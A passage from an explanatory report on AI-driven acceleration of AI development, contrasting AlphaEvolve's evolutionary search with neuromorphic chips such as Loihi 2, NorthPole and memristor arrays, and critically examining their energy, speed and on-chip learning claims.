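AlphaEvolve is clearly evolutionary. Google executives Kohli and Vahdat call it an "evolutionary algorithm agent" in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*. They also speak of "self-improving algorithms", which is misleading because AlphaEvolve improves other algorithms, while its own search procedure stays as people wrote it, except for some of the instructions in its prompts.

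Google has also not published a comparison showing that the kernel or the circuit required evolution. An agent that repeatedly rewrites and times a program might have found the same improvements. Anthropic's test of speeding up training code works this way, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of 52 times without a population of programs or selection among parents. This shows that evolution is not the only way to automate this kind of work, but the two results aren't comparable in size, since Gemini's kernel was already highly optimised and Anthropic's starting code left far more room for improvement.

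The coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI probably account for much more of the recent acceleration than evolutionary search does. Neither company describes its agents as an evolutionary system, though either might use evolutionary search in unpublished work. METR estimates that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but it doesn't break that figure down by method. Google's results show that evolutionary search has made some parts of AI development faster, but the gains are small compared with the yearly rate of progress.

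None of these companies reports using neuromorphic chips for this work. AlphaEvolve tests its kernels on TPUs and GPUs, OpenAI counts its training experiments in GPUs, and Recursive Superintelligence has signed a $410 million cloud computing deal with Amazon. A TPU is a conventional digital chip built for multiplying matrices, although Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described AlphaEvolve's circuit as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

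## How does neuromorphic hardware work, and does it run today's AI more cheaply?

TPUs and GPUs keep most of a large model's weights in separate memory chips and fetch them when needed. Fetching a number takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy for one access to off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. One access delivers 64 bits, or four 16-bit weights, so fetching each weight takes at least 325 picojoules. These figures describe an older generation of chips. The memory in current AI systems is more efficient, but fetching still uses more energy than calculating.

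Neuromorphic hardware places memory beside computation and is active only when a signal arrives, which can save a lot of energy on small tasks with sparse signals. For large language models, published tests don't yet show that neuromorphic chips are cheaper than GPUs that run efficient software and serve many users at once.

### Why generating text takes so much energy

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An ordinary model uses all its weights for each token. The 8 billion weights of Llama 3 8B take up 16 gigabytes. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory, or all the weights about 209 times a second. This limits it to about 209 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

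Companies get around this limit by serving many users in one batch. With 64 users, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them for 64 tokens. It also reads a separate cache for each user, which stores intermediate results from the earlier text and takes up about 0.54 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens. In total, the GPU reads 16 + (64 × 0.54) = 51 gigabytes for 64 tokens, or 0.8 gigabytes per token, compared with 16.5 for a single user.

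Energy use follows the same pattern. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) accounts for the energy per token of two recent NVIDIA systems using only the number of bytes read and the time taken. A GPU is therefore least efficient in a test with a single user, which is also where placing memory beside computation helps most.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The standard unit of a spiking network is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It stores a number called the membrane potential, after the voltage across the membrane of a nerve cell. At each time step, some of the potential leaks away and the neuron adds its new input:

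U(t) = λ × U(t − 1) + X(t)

U is the potential, X is the input, and λ is the share of the potential that remains after the leak. When U reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse, or spike, and its potential resets. Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the input is 0.3 at every step:

| Step | Left from the previous step | New input | Potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | No |
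| 2 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.57 | No |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.81 | No |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 1.03 | Yes |

If the potential resets to 0, this input produces a spike every four steps. A stronger input produces spikes more often. A constant input of 0.1 or less never produces a spike, because the leak keeps the potential below the threshold.

While a neuron is silent, the neurons it connects to don't have to fetch a weight or calculate anything for that connection. When a spike arrives, its value is 1, so the receiving neuron adds the weight without multiplying.

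The drawback of spikes is that each one carries little information. *SpikeMLLM* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve on the usual scheme, in which a 4-bit signal with 16 possible values takes 15 time steps and the number 5 becomes five spikes. Suppose a spiking neuron has 1,000 inputs, each of which fires in 10% of the steps. Over 15 steps, it performs 1,500 additions, while an ordinary neuron would multiply and add 1,000 times. If the inputs fire in only 2% of the steps, the spiking neuron performs 300 additions.

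SpikeMLLM shortens the code by giving three time steps the values 1, 2 and 4. The number 5 then takes two spikes, one in the first step and one in the third. Negative numbers use negative spikes.

A spiking chip therefore saves energy only if most of its neurons are inactive most of the time. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), the savings are most reliable in sensors that are always on but rarely detect anything. As neurons fire more often, the chip uses more energy to send messages and the savings shrink.

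### The main chips

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 uses both methods of saving energy. It has 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for 8,192 neurons. The cores send messages only for results that aren't zero. Because these messages can carry whole numbers as well as simple pulses, Loihi 2 can also run networks that aren't strictly spiking. The largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, connects 1,152 chips and has room for 1.15 billion neurons.

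SpiNNaker2, from Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip simulates neurons in software on 152 small Arm processors, similar to those in household electronics. In 2023, researchers ran a small recurrent language model on one of these chips.

IBM's NorthPole is brain-inspired but not strictly spiking. It runs ordinary neural networks with low-precision numbers and uses only the first method, with 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory on the chip. Conventional AI chips from Groq and Cerebras also keep weights in on-chip memory, so this advantage isn't unique to neuromorphic hardware.

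Memristor arrays go further by calculating inside the memory. A memristor is a component that keeps the electrical resistance it is set to. An array stores each weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows. The current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from several cells add up on a shared wire. With voltages of 2 and 1 and conductances of 3 and 4, the wire carries (2 × 3) + (1 × 4) = 10 units of current. An array can multiply by a whole matrix this way without moving the weights.

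However, the results are analogue currents, and converting them into digital numbers takes energy. Conductances can also drift after they are set. If only part of a model fits into the arrays, the conversion and the remaining digital circuits can use most of the energy.

### A language model on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test of a language model on neuromorphic hardware. They ran a model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. The model's design, from *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024), avoids matrix multiplication by restricting nearly all weights to −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a common scale. If a unit's inputs are 5, 2 and 4 and its weights are 1, 0 and −1, it only has to calculate 5 − 4. The network is also recurrent, so its memory of the text doesn't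 grow as the text gets longer.

The main comparison was with a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. It ran two Transformers, one with 400 million weights and one with 500 million. Abreu and colleagues also listed results for an H100 running the 370-million-weight model. All the tests processed one text at a time:

| | Loihi 2 | Jetson, two Transformers | H100, same model as Loihi 2 |
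|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, tokens per second | 41.5 | 12.6–15.4 | 13.2–13.5 |
| Writing, millijoules per token | 405 | 719–1,200 | 9,800–10,100 |
| Reading a 500-token prompt, millijoules per token | 3.7 | 11.7–17.9 | 6.1 |
| Reading a 16,000-token prompt, millijoules per token | 3.7 | 5.3–11.5 | 0.9 |

Loihi 2 generated text almost three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half as much energy per token. Its speed stayed the same for longer texts, while the Transformers slowed down on the longest ones.

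The study shows how unreliable projections can be. Abreu and colleagues ran one of the model's 24 blocks on a single chip and estimated that the whole model would generate 71.3 tokens a second, using 59 millijoules per token. When they ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips, they measured 41.5 tokens a second and 405 millijoules per token, nearly seven times the estimated energy. They expect further optimisation to bring energy use close to the original estimate.

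The 24-chip system also lacked the layers that turn tokens into internal signals and back. The output layer alone would need seven more chips. Abreu and colleagues expect that adding the missing layers would have little effect on speed but would increase power use.

### How comparisons mislead

Some of Loihi 2's lead over the Jetson may come from the model rather than the chip, because the comparison changes the model, the number format and the chip at once. The Jetson ran Transformers with 16-bit numbers because it didn't support the software needed by the model that ran on Loihi 2. That model's design is also faster on ordinary GPUs. In the 2024 study, one layer took 3.79 milliseconds on a GPU, compared with 13.87 for a Transformer layer.

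The model prepared for Loihi 2 also scored lower on six language tests, averaging 39.8% compared with 51.1% for the 500-million-weight Transformer. If a less capable model needs several attempts or gives more wrong answers, it may not use less energy per correct answer, even if it uses less per token.

A more serious problem is that both GPUs ran very slowly. NVIDIA rated the Jetson's memory at 68 gigabytes a second at launch. A model with 400 million 16-bit weights takes up 0.8 gigabytes, so the memory could supply the weights for 85 tokens a second. The measured speed was at most 15.2 tokens a second. At 85 tokens a second and the device's full 15 watts, each token would take about 180 millijoules, less than half of Loihi 2's 405. Real software doesn't quite reach the memory's limit, but better software could have reversed the result.

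The H100 was even further from its limit. Its memory could deliver all the weights of a 370-million-parameter model about 4,500 times a second, but the H100 generated fewer than 14 tokens a second, slightly slower than the Jetson at its best. Loihi 2's 24-fold energy advantage over the H100 is therefore weak evidence that the chip itself is more efficient.

With enough parallel work, the H100 became more energy-efficient than Loihi 2. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so the GPU reuses each weight many times, as it does when serving a batch of users. On the 16,000-token prompt, the H100 used a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2 did with the same model.

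In 2024, IBM reported that 16 of its NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second. The cards drew 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token. IBM reported that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU, despite being made with older manufacturing technology. But the GPU in this comparison was set to respond as fast as possible, so it worked in small batches and used each weight it read inefficiently. The result is relevant to services that need very fast replies, but NorthPole's advantage would be smaller if users could wait slightly longer.

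The 672 watts also cover only the cards, not the server that houses them. If a neuromorphic chip uses 1 watt where a conventional one uses 5, and the rest of the device uses 10, switching chips cuts the chip's power by 80% but the device's power by only 27%, from 15 watts to 11.

The comparison can also depend on where researchers measure power. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) compares the same language model running on a small Arm computer and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The FPGA read a 256-token prompt in 0.42 seconds, and the Arm computer took about 3 seconds. The Arm energy figure covers everything the computer drew from its power adapter, while the FPGA figure is an estimate for the card alone. According to the paper, subtracting each device's idle power doesn't correct this mismatch.

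### The 2026 language models

Newer work suggests larger gains are possible, but most of the figures don't come from existing neuromorphic chips. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) continued training the 370-million-weight model so that many of its internal signals became exactly zero. This removed about 80% of the arithmetic in the blocks that run on Loihi 2, but the model's average score on four language tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

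They didn't run the sparse model on Loihi 2. They took the 41.5 tokens a second that Abreu and colleagues had reported and multiplied it by two factors:

sparse speed = 41.5 × 1 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67) × 1 / 0.20

The first factor is the expected saving in messages between chips, since 67% of the signals at chip boundaries remain. The second is based on the assumption that a block with 20% of the arithmetic takes 20% of the time. With unrounded values, the two together give about 224 tokens a second, 5.4 times the earlier speed.

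Richter and colleagues summarise their projection as up to 37 times the speed of a Transformer on the Jetson, with one sixteenth of the energy. These ratios match their figures for a 500-token prompt, where the Jetson was slowest. For an 8,000-token prompt with the same Transformer, their figures give 6 times the speed and a quarter of the energy. For generating text, they give 15 to 17 times the speed.

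Less arithmetic doesn't always save as much time as this formula assumes. In *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested Loihi 2 and two commercial chips, BrainChip's AKD1000 and SynSense's Speck. They found that total arithmetic is a poor guide to speed because the cores wait for one another at the end of each time step. If four cores each perform 100 operations, and sparsity removes 80 from three of them but none from the fourth, the total falls from 400 to 160 but the step takes just as long. The sparse language model's projection for reading prompts accounts for the slowest block but not for uneven work among the cores within a block.

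Two other projects convert existing models into spiking form. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They claim that their system, SDLLM, uses as little as one thirteenth of the energy of a comparable 4-bit model. They present it as inspiration for future neuromorphic chips, and their list of contributions doesn't mention running it on an existing chip.

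SpikeMLLM, which has the same lead author, handles images as well as text and works with models of up to 72 billion weights. Its developers designed a special accelerator for it and report 9 times the throughput and 25.8 times the power efficiency of a GPU. But the GPU used 16-bit numbers, while SpikeMLLM's spikes represent numbers with 4 bits or fewer. With the full 15 time steps, a spiking layer produces exactly the same result as a layer in an ordinary 4-bit network, so a GPU running the 4-bit network would be a better baseline for measuring what the spikes and the special circuits add.

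*Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is the furthest removed from tests on real neuromorphic hardware. It measures a model's sparsity on a GPU, then calculates speed and energy use from the time and energy it assumes for each operation and memory transfer.

| Language-model work | Hardware behind the figures | Measured or projected? |
|---|---|---|
| 370-million-weight model, 2025 | 24 Loihi 2 chips | Measured, without the input and output layers |
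| Sparse version, 2026 | The same Loihi 2 tests | Projected |
| NorthPole, 2024 | 16 NorthPole cards | Measured, cards only |
| SpikeMLLM | Special accelerator design | Reported for the design, not an existing neuromorphic chip |
| SymbolicLight V2 | FPGA | Speed measured, energy estimated from card power |
| Neuromorphic diffusion models | GPU and assumed hardware costs | Calculated |

### The chip that was 478 times faster

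In July 2026, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reported on a memristor chip that a team led by Peking University had described in Science. The chip reconstructs the shape of the brain's folded surface, which could help surgeons navigate during an operation. The title of the university's own announcement, *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), makes an even broader claim than Chik's headline, but the chip doesn't think at the speed of a brain.

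The calculation moves a surface into place in many small steps. After each step, the system checks the error and chooses the size of the next one. Each step depends on the previous one, which can leave much of a GPU idle. The chip performs these steps in purpose-built circuits and uses the drift in its memristors' conductance, which is usually a nuisance.

According to the abstract of the Science paper *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), the new chip was 50 to 478 times as fast as an NVIDIA A100 on the whole task, based on both hardware measurements and simulations. The A100 dates from 2020, and NVIDIA has since released several faster generations. Compared with other specialised hardware, the new chip was 4 to 36 times as fast at the underlying calculation and used 12 to 25 times less power.

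That result is still impressive, but it is weak evidence about language models. The memristor arrays cover 0.28 square millimetres and run one specialised calculation. A language model needs billions of weights, which a GPU can process much more efficiently than a long series of small, dependent steps.

### What limits scale

Keeping weights on the chip saves energy, but on-chip memory is small. In the Loihi 2 test, each chip held one block of the model, about 12.6 million weights. At that rate, all 1,152 chips of Hala Point would hold about 14.5 billion weights, and a trillion-weight model such as Kimi K2 would need almost 80,000 chips. Engineers might pack the weights more tightly, since Intel gives Hala Point's capacity as 128 billion connections, but that is still far below a trillion.

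Wider networks also create much more traffic. Yik and colleagues calculate that when each core's memory is already full, doubling the width of every layer increases total traffic eightfold. The number of weights quadruples, so each layer needs four times as many cores. The number of messages doubles, and each message has to reach four times as many cores.

Careful placement can reduce the delays. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, found that running time can grow faster than a layer's size if engineers arrange the layer's cores in a simple rectangle, but grows only in proportion to its size with better arrangements. Yik and colleagues made networks up to 3.86 times as fast as earlier hand-tuned versions with the same accuracy by training them to be sparser and distributing them more evenly across the cores.

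This kind of tuning takes expertise that few programmers have. Timcheck and his colleagues at Intel write that mainstream adoption has been slow partly because neuromorphic chips and their software differ so much from one another and from conventional computers. GPUs have well-optimised software and a large community of developers. They also account for roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators, according to an estimate that Patel and Singh cite.

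### What companies use the chips for

Companies sell neuromorphic chips mainly for small devices that process sensor signals. One such chip, Speck, works with cameras that report only changes in brightness, and typically uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on vision tasks.

*Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a robotic fingertip built by Analog Devices. Inside it, Innatera's 2.8 by 2.6 millimetre Pulsar chip runs a spiking network of about 200 neurons, which distinguishes paper, plastic, foam and wood with 98% accuracy as the finger moves over them. The article calls this one of the first production uses of neuromorphic hardware in a robot. It reports a 25-fold power saving over a conventional AI chip but doesn't explain how this was measured.

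The same article mentions a condition-monitoring system from 42 Technology that runs on 600 microwatts and costs less than $10. At that power, two AA batteries would last about a year. Neuromorphic hardware works best on tasks like this one, where the network is small, the signals are sparse and there is only one stream of data.

Patel and Singh conclude that neuromorphic computing isn't ready for production use with the largest language models. SpiNNaker2 systems are sold mostly to research institutions, and Loihi 2 remains a research chip.

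### Training still happens on GPUs

Nobody appears to have trained a large language model on neuromorphic hardware. Even the model that Abreu and colleagues ran on Loihi 2 was trained on GPUs. Training on eight H100s took about five hours for the version with 370 million weights and 173 hours for one with 2.7 billion. SDLLM and SpikeMLLM also start from models that others had trained conventionally.

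Training needs much more memory than running a finished model. With the AdamW optimiser and four-byte numbers, a GPU uses 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and two running averages. In a finished model, a weight limited to −1, 0 or 1 fits into two bits, one sixty-fourth as much. The intermediate results of backpropagation take up more memory still. Chips with little memory and low-precision numbers are therefore poorly suited to training, although some can make smaller adjustments to their weights while running.

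Spikes also make training difficult because they have no useful slope. A tiny change in a neuron's potential usually has no effect on its output, but at the threshold it triggers a spike. Researchers use a surrogate gradient, a smooth stand-in for the slope that lets backpropagation work. This method runs well on GPUs, so it has made spiking networks easier to train without reducing the need for GPUs.

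At present, neuromorphic chips could therefore make it cheaper to run a model, but not to train its successor. Lower running costs could still count as a degree 2 gain if they let developers test more ideas for the same money, but none of these projects reports using the chips to develop better AI.

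## Can neuromorphic hardware keep learning after deployment?

Some neuromorphic chips can change their weights while they run, which engineers call on-chip learning. It is the best technical basis for Noreika's claim that such chips would let AI systems learn continuously while using little energy. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, chips learned to recognise new objects and human actions using very little energy. But GPUs had already trained the networks' earlier layers, and only the last layer or two learned on the chips.

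### Why spikes have no useful slope

*Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the slope of a spiking neuron's output is zero below and above the threshold and infinite exactly at it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along the path from the error back to each weight, so a single zero stops the error signal from reaching any weight further back on that path.

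With a surrogate gradient, the neuron still sends ordinary spikes, and only the backward calculation uses the smooth stand-in. One common stand-in has the shape of a triangle:

ψ(U) = max(0, 1 − |U − θ| / δ)

U is the potential, θ is the threshold and δ sets the width of the triangle. With θ = 1 and δ = 0.5, a neuron with a potential of 0.8 gets a slope of 0.6, while one at 0.4 gets 0. Neurons that nearly fired, or only just did, therefore receive most of the correction.

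Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, present surrogate gradients as a particularly flexible and efficient way to train spiking networks. The method has a weaker theoretical basis than ordinary backpropagation. According to *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024), the surrogate slope can match the true slope of the firing probability in networks whose neurons fire at random. In general, though, the resulting updates don't follow the slope of any single error function.

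The larger problem for neuromorphic chips is memory. A neuron's potential depends on its earlier inputs, so backpropagation has to work backwards through time as well as through the layers, which requires the state of every neuron at every step. A network of 1,000 neurons that runs for 2,000 steps has to store 2 million values before the backward calculation can start. Patankar and Gowda (2026), in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, add that chips such as Loihi support on-chip learning only with local rules or very limited precision. Developers therefore usually train a spiking network on a GPU and copy the finished weights to the chip.

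### Learning from local signals

A local learning rule changes a connection using only signals available at that connection. The most common one on neuromorphic hardware, according to the review *Spiking Neural Networks in Imaging*, is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). It compares when the two neurons on either side of a connection fire. If Δt is the receiving neuron's spike time minus the sending neuron's, the usual formula is:

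Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ × e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

Here Δw is the change in the weight, A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible increase and decrease, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap between spikes grows. Suppose A₊ is 0.010, A₋ is 0.012 and τ is 20 milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, it may have helped cause that spike, and the weight rises by 0.0061. If it fires 10 milliseconds after, the weight falls by 0.0073. If it fires 40 milliseconds before, the weight rises by only 0.0014.

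STDP detects which signals tend to occur together, but not whether changing a connection is useful. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) gives the example of an animal that turns left in a maze. The same neurons fire together whether or not it finds food there, so STDP strengthens the same connections in both cases. STDP also changes weights whenever neurons fire together, so new memories soon overwrite old ones.

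Three-factor rules address both problems by multiplying the local change by a third signal, such as reward or novelty. With a reward signal, the connections that produced the left turn strengthen only if the animal finds food. With a novelty signal, familiar inputs do not change the weights.

A reward often arrives long after the spikes that earned it. Each connection therefore keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of its recent activity. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, worked out how to combine such traces with an error signal so that the result approximates backpropagation. In their method, e-prop, each weight changes by

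Δw = −η × L × e

where η is the step size, L is a learning signal that tells the neuron how the network's output was wrong, and e is the trace. For a simple neuron, the trace shrinks by a fixed factor at each step and grows when an input spike arrives, by an amount equal to the surrogate slope ψ. Suppose a spike arrives when ψ is 0.6, and the trace keeps 90% of its value per step. Five steps later it stands at 0.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.35. If the learning signal is then −0.4 and the step size is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.014.

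The trace is updated forward in time, so the network doesn't need to store its history. It needs one trace per connection, or a million for 1,000 fully connected neurons, however long the network runs. The method is also approximate, because the learning signal ignores how a spike affects other neurons later on.

Even so, e-prop nearly matched full backpropagation through time at recognising speech sounds, though it generally learns more slowly. In another test, the network had to count visual cues on its left and right, then turn towards the side with more. It learned the task even though it received an error signal only in the last 150 milliseconds of a 2,250-millisecond trial.

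Hardware designers have begun to build parts of this method. *SENECA* describes a digital neuromorphic processor that calculates e-prop's traces. In *PCM-trace*, Demirağ, Moro and colleagues (2021) proposed storing the traces in phase-change memory, whose drift would make them fade. In *Actor–critic networks with analogue memristors mimicking reward-based learning*, an agent with memristor weights learned the shortest route to a reward, a six-step path, in about 50 attempts. Training used 28.2 microjoules.

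### New objects and actions on Loihi 2

*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test of continual learning on a neuromorphic chip. The system learned to recognise 40 categories of object from short video clips in a robotics dataset, processing each frame only once. A conventional network, EfficientNet-B0, ran on a GPU with frozen weights and turned each frame into a list of 1,280 numbers. Only the last layer learned, and it ran on Loihi 2.

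Each neuron in the last layer stores one example, or prototype, in its input weights. For each frame, the system works as follows:

1. Every neuron compares the frame's numbers with its own prototype.
2. The neuron with the closest match fires first and silences the others. Its label is the prediction.
3. If no prototype is similar enough, an unused neuron copies the frame's numbers into its weights.
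4. A computer connected to the chip checks the prediction against the correct label. If the prediction was wrong, an unused neuron stores the frame as a new prototype.

Suppose each frame had only three numbers, and the chip had stored a mug as (1, 0, 0) and a laptop as (0, 1, 0). To measure similarity, a neuron multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A frame of (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.8 for the mug and 0.6 for the laptop, so the chip predicts a mug. If the frame shows a laptop, the chip stores it as a second laptop prototype. A frame of (0.6, 0, 0.8) scores 0.6 for the mug and 0 for the laptop. Both scores are below 0.71, the threshold the researchers used in one test, so the chip treats the frame as something new.

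The researchers compared this with several methods on a Jetson Orin Nano, the small NVIDIA computer from the language-model tests. Replay stores old frames and mixes them with new ones during training. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) also keeps track of how the 1,280 numbers vary together. The accuracies are for 25 clips per category:

| Learning method | Hardware | Accuracy | Time per frame | Energy per frame |
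|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, written once | Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| Prototypes, adjusted over time | Jetson processor (CPU) | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| Prototypes, adjusted over time | Jetson GPU | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
| Replay | Jetson GPU | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| SLDA | Jetson GPU | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

Loihi 2 used 341 times less energy than replay on the GPU, with nearly the same accuracy. The fairest comparison is with the prototype method on the Jetson's CPU, where Loihi 2 used 70 times less energy but was only 1.6 times as fast. Loihi 2 performed more than six times as many operations as the prototype method, but it used less energy because each operation took place next to the memory holding the weight.

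These ratios have less practical value because the table leaves out the frozen network that processes each frame first. The most efficient version of that network used 6.7 millijoules on the Jetson's GPU, not counting idle power, while the prototype learning step used 1.15. Removing the learning step would therefore save only about 15% of the combined energy.

The time and energy figures also come from a chip configuration that holds up to 300 prototypes, but the researchers' emulation of the chip needed roughly 1,300 to reach about 90% accuracy. Loihi 2's workload grows with the number of prototypes, while the workloads of replay and SLDA stay fixed, so its advantage over those two methods would probably be smaller at that accuracy.

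A follow-up by Hajizada, Neumeier and colleagues (2026), in *CLANE*, put the whole network on one Loihi 2 chip. It recognised human actions filmed with a camera that reports only changes in brightness. The researchers trained the feature layers on a GPU with surrogate gradients, using 38 kinds of action, and then froze them. The last layer learned 12 new actions on the chip from ten examples of each. For comparison, they ran two conventional networks on the Jetson with the same learning method:

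| | Accuracy on new actions | Time per clip | Energy per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, Loihi 2 | 70.4% | 4.79 ms | 3.78 mJ |
| Frame-by-frame network, Jetson | 73.0% | 80 ms | 427 mJ |
| Whole-clip network, Jetson | 74.9% | 9.0 ms | 2.0 mJ |

The headline claim of using over 100 times less energy refers to the frame-by-frame network. The whole-clip network was more accurate than Loihi 2 and used about half the energy, but took nearly twice as long. It would also need extra time or computation to handle a live stream, because it processes a clip all at once.

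The choice of learning method had a larger effect on accuracy. SLDA, running on the Jetson with the spiking network's features, reached 85.3%, about 15 points more than Loihi 2. But SLDA needs a large table of numbers that every update can read and change, which doesn't suit a chip whose connections learn from local signals. Its learning step on the Jetson also used 111 millijoules, while Loihi 2's used 0.12.

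### Memristors drift and wear out

Memristor arrays calculate inside the memory, so learning there could avoid even more data movement. But learning strains the components far more than running a finished network does. The review *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* explains that a finished network needs each cell written once, or occasionally refreshed, while training rewrites the cells repeatedly. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) notes that memristors survive a limited number of writes and that each write takes a lot of energy. A cell's conductance can also drift after writing, which slowly changes what the network has learned.

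*Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) reduced these problems by writing with weak pulses that only lower a memristor's conductance. Each weight is the difference between the conductances of two memristors. If these are 60 and 40, the weight is 20. A pulse that lowers the first to 59 reduces the weight to 19, while one that lowers the second to 39 raises it to 21. The weight can therefore move in either direction, but both conductances gradually approach their minimum, and the memristors eventually need a reset.

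Two memristor layers learned to tell four species of bear apart, using 32 numbers per image from a frozen network trained on ordinary photographs. Each layer had its own local target, so the method needed no backward error signals. Accuracy averaged 89.6% over five runs, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same memristors and about 93.8% in software. The memristors stored and updated the weights in these two-layer tests, but an ordinary computer did the multiplications.

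The weights were stable. Of 3,456 memristors set to conductances between 16 and 100 microsiemens, about 91% had drifted by less than 3 microsiemens after 90 days. One trained network showed no loss of accuracy over two months.

Four memristors also withstood 1.5 million pulses with regular resets. Training took around 1,000 pulses per memristor, so an array could be trained at least 1,500 times, which is plenty for occasional retraining. But a memristor that received one pulse every second would reach 1.5 million in about 17 days, and the test doesn't show how much longer it would last.

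Another approach is to learn in one kind of memory and store the result in another. C2N, a French nanotechnology laboratory, describes a hybrid memory that can work as a ferroelectric capacitor or as a memristor. *Resistive switching memristors*, a review, explains that ferroelectric switching generally wears out more slowly than the memristor's switching, which makes it better suited to the many small updates made during training. The memristor mode can then store the trained weights for everyday use.

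### Keeping old knowledge

Renaudineau and colleagues also switched an array back and forth between recognising bears and birds. It relearned each task successfully, but every switch erased the previous weights, so they don't count this as continual learning, which requires learning a new task without losing the old one.

Catastrophic forgetting makes this difficult, because training a network to recognise birds can change the weights it uses to recognise bears. In the object experiment, Hajizada and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from a category's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over all categories. With one clip per category, ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer lost 65 percentage points. The prototypes on Loihi 2 lost 13, partly because 40 categories are harder to tell apart than a few.

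The methods against forgetting each have a cost:

- Replay needs memory for old examples. In the object experiment it kept 800 frames and rehearsed 50 of them with each new one.
- Adding neurons protects old prototypes because new learning doesn't overwrite them, but the network keeps growing. Loihi 2 writes each prototype only once, so it needs about twice as many as a version that can adjust them.
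- Metaplasticity makes a neuron harder to change as it proves reliable. In the researchers' simulations, two correct predictions halve a new neuron's learning rate, and six cut it to a quarter. With 8-bit weights, this version lost another 1.5 to 6.2 points of accuracy, because many of the updates became smaller than the smallest step a weight could take.

How long the hardware's own memory lasts also matters. *Material-Timescale Matching in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks for Continual Myoelectric Decoding* (2026) compared six memristor models on muscle signals that changed over time. Longer memory could reduce forgetting, but it didn't by itself determine how well a network performed overall.

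None of these methods requires a neuromorphic chip. The Jetson ran the prototype method more accurately than Loihi 2 and still handled each frame in about half a millisecond. Language models on ordinary hardware can also adapt to examples in a prompt without changing any weights, although they have to process those examples with every query. Loihi 2's advantage is that it uses much less energy for each small update, which matters most in battery-powered devices such as robots and wearables.

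### Learning under a fixed rule

After learning 40 categories, Loihi 2 holds more prototypes than at the start, but its engineers set the similarity threshold and the procedure for storing new examples in advance, so it would learn a 41st category the same way as the first. It gets better at recognising objects but not at learning, so this is at most a degree 1 gain. To show that learning itself had improved, researchers would have to find that an experienced chip needs fewer examples than a fresh one to learn the same new categories.

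Researchers can improve a learning procedure before a chip uses it. In learning-to-learn, an outer training process adjusts a network over many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* applies this method to a spiking network that learns robot arm movements with a variant of e-prop. This is closer to improving the learning rule than anything in the Loihi 2 experiments. But people design the outer process and choose its training tasks, and the movements that the network learns afterwards don't change that process.

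## Have evolution and neuromorphic hardware been combined?

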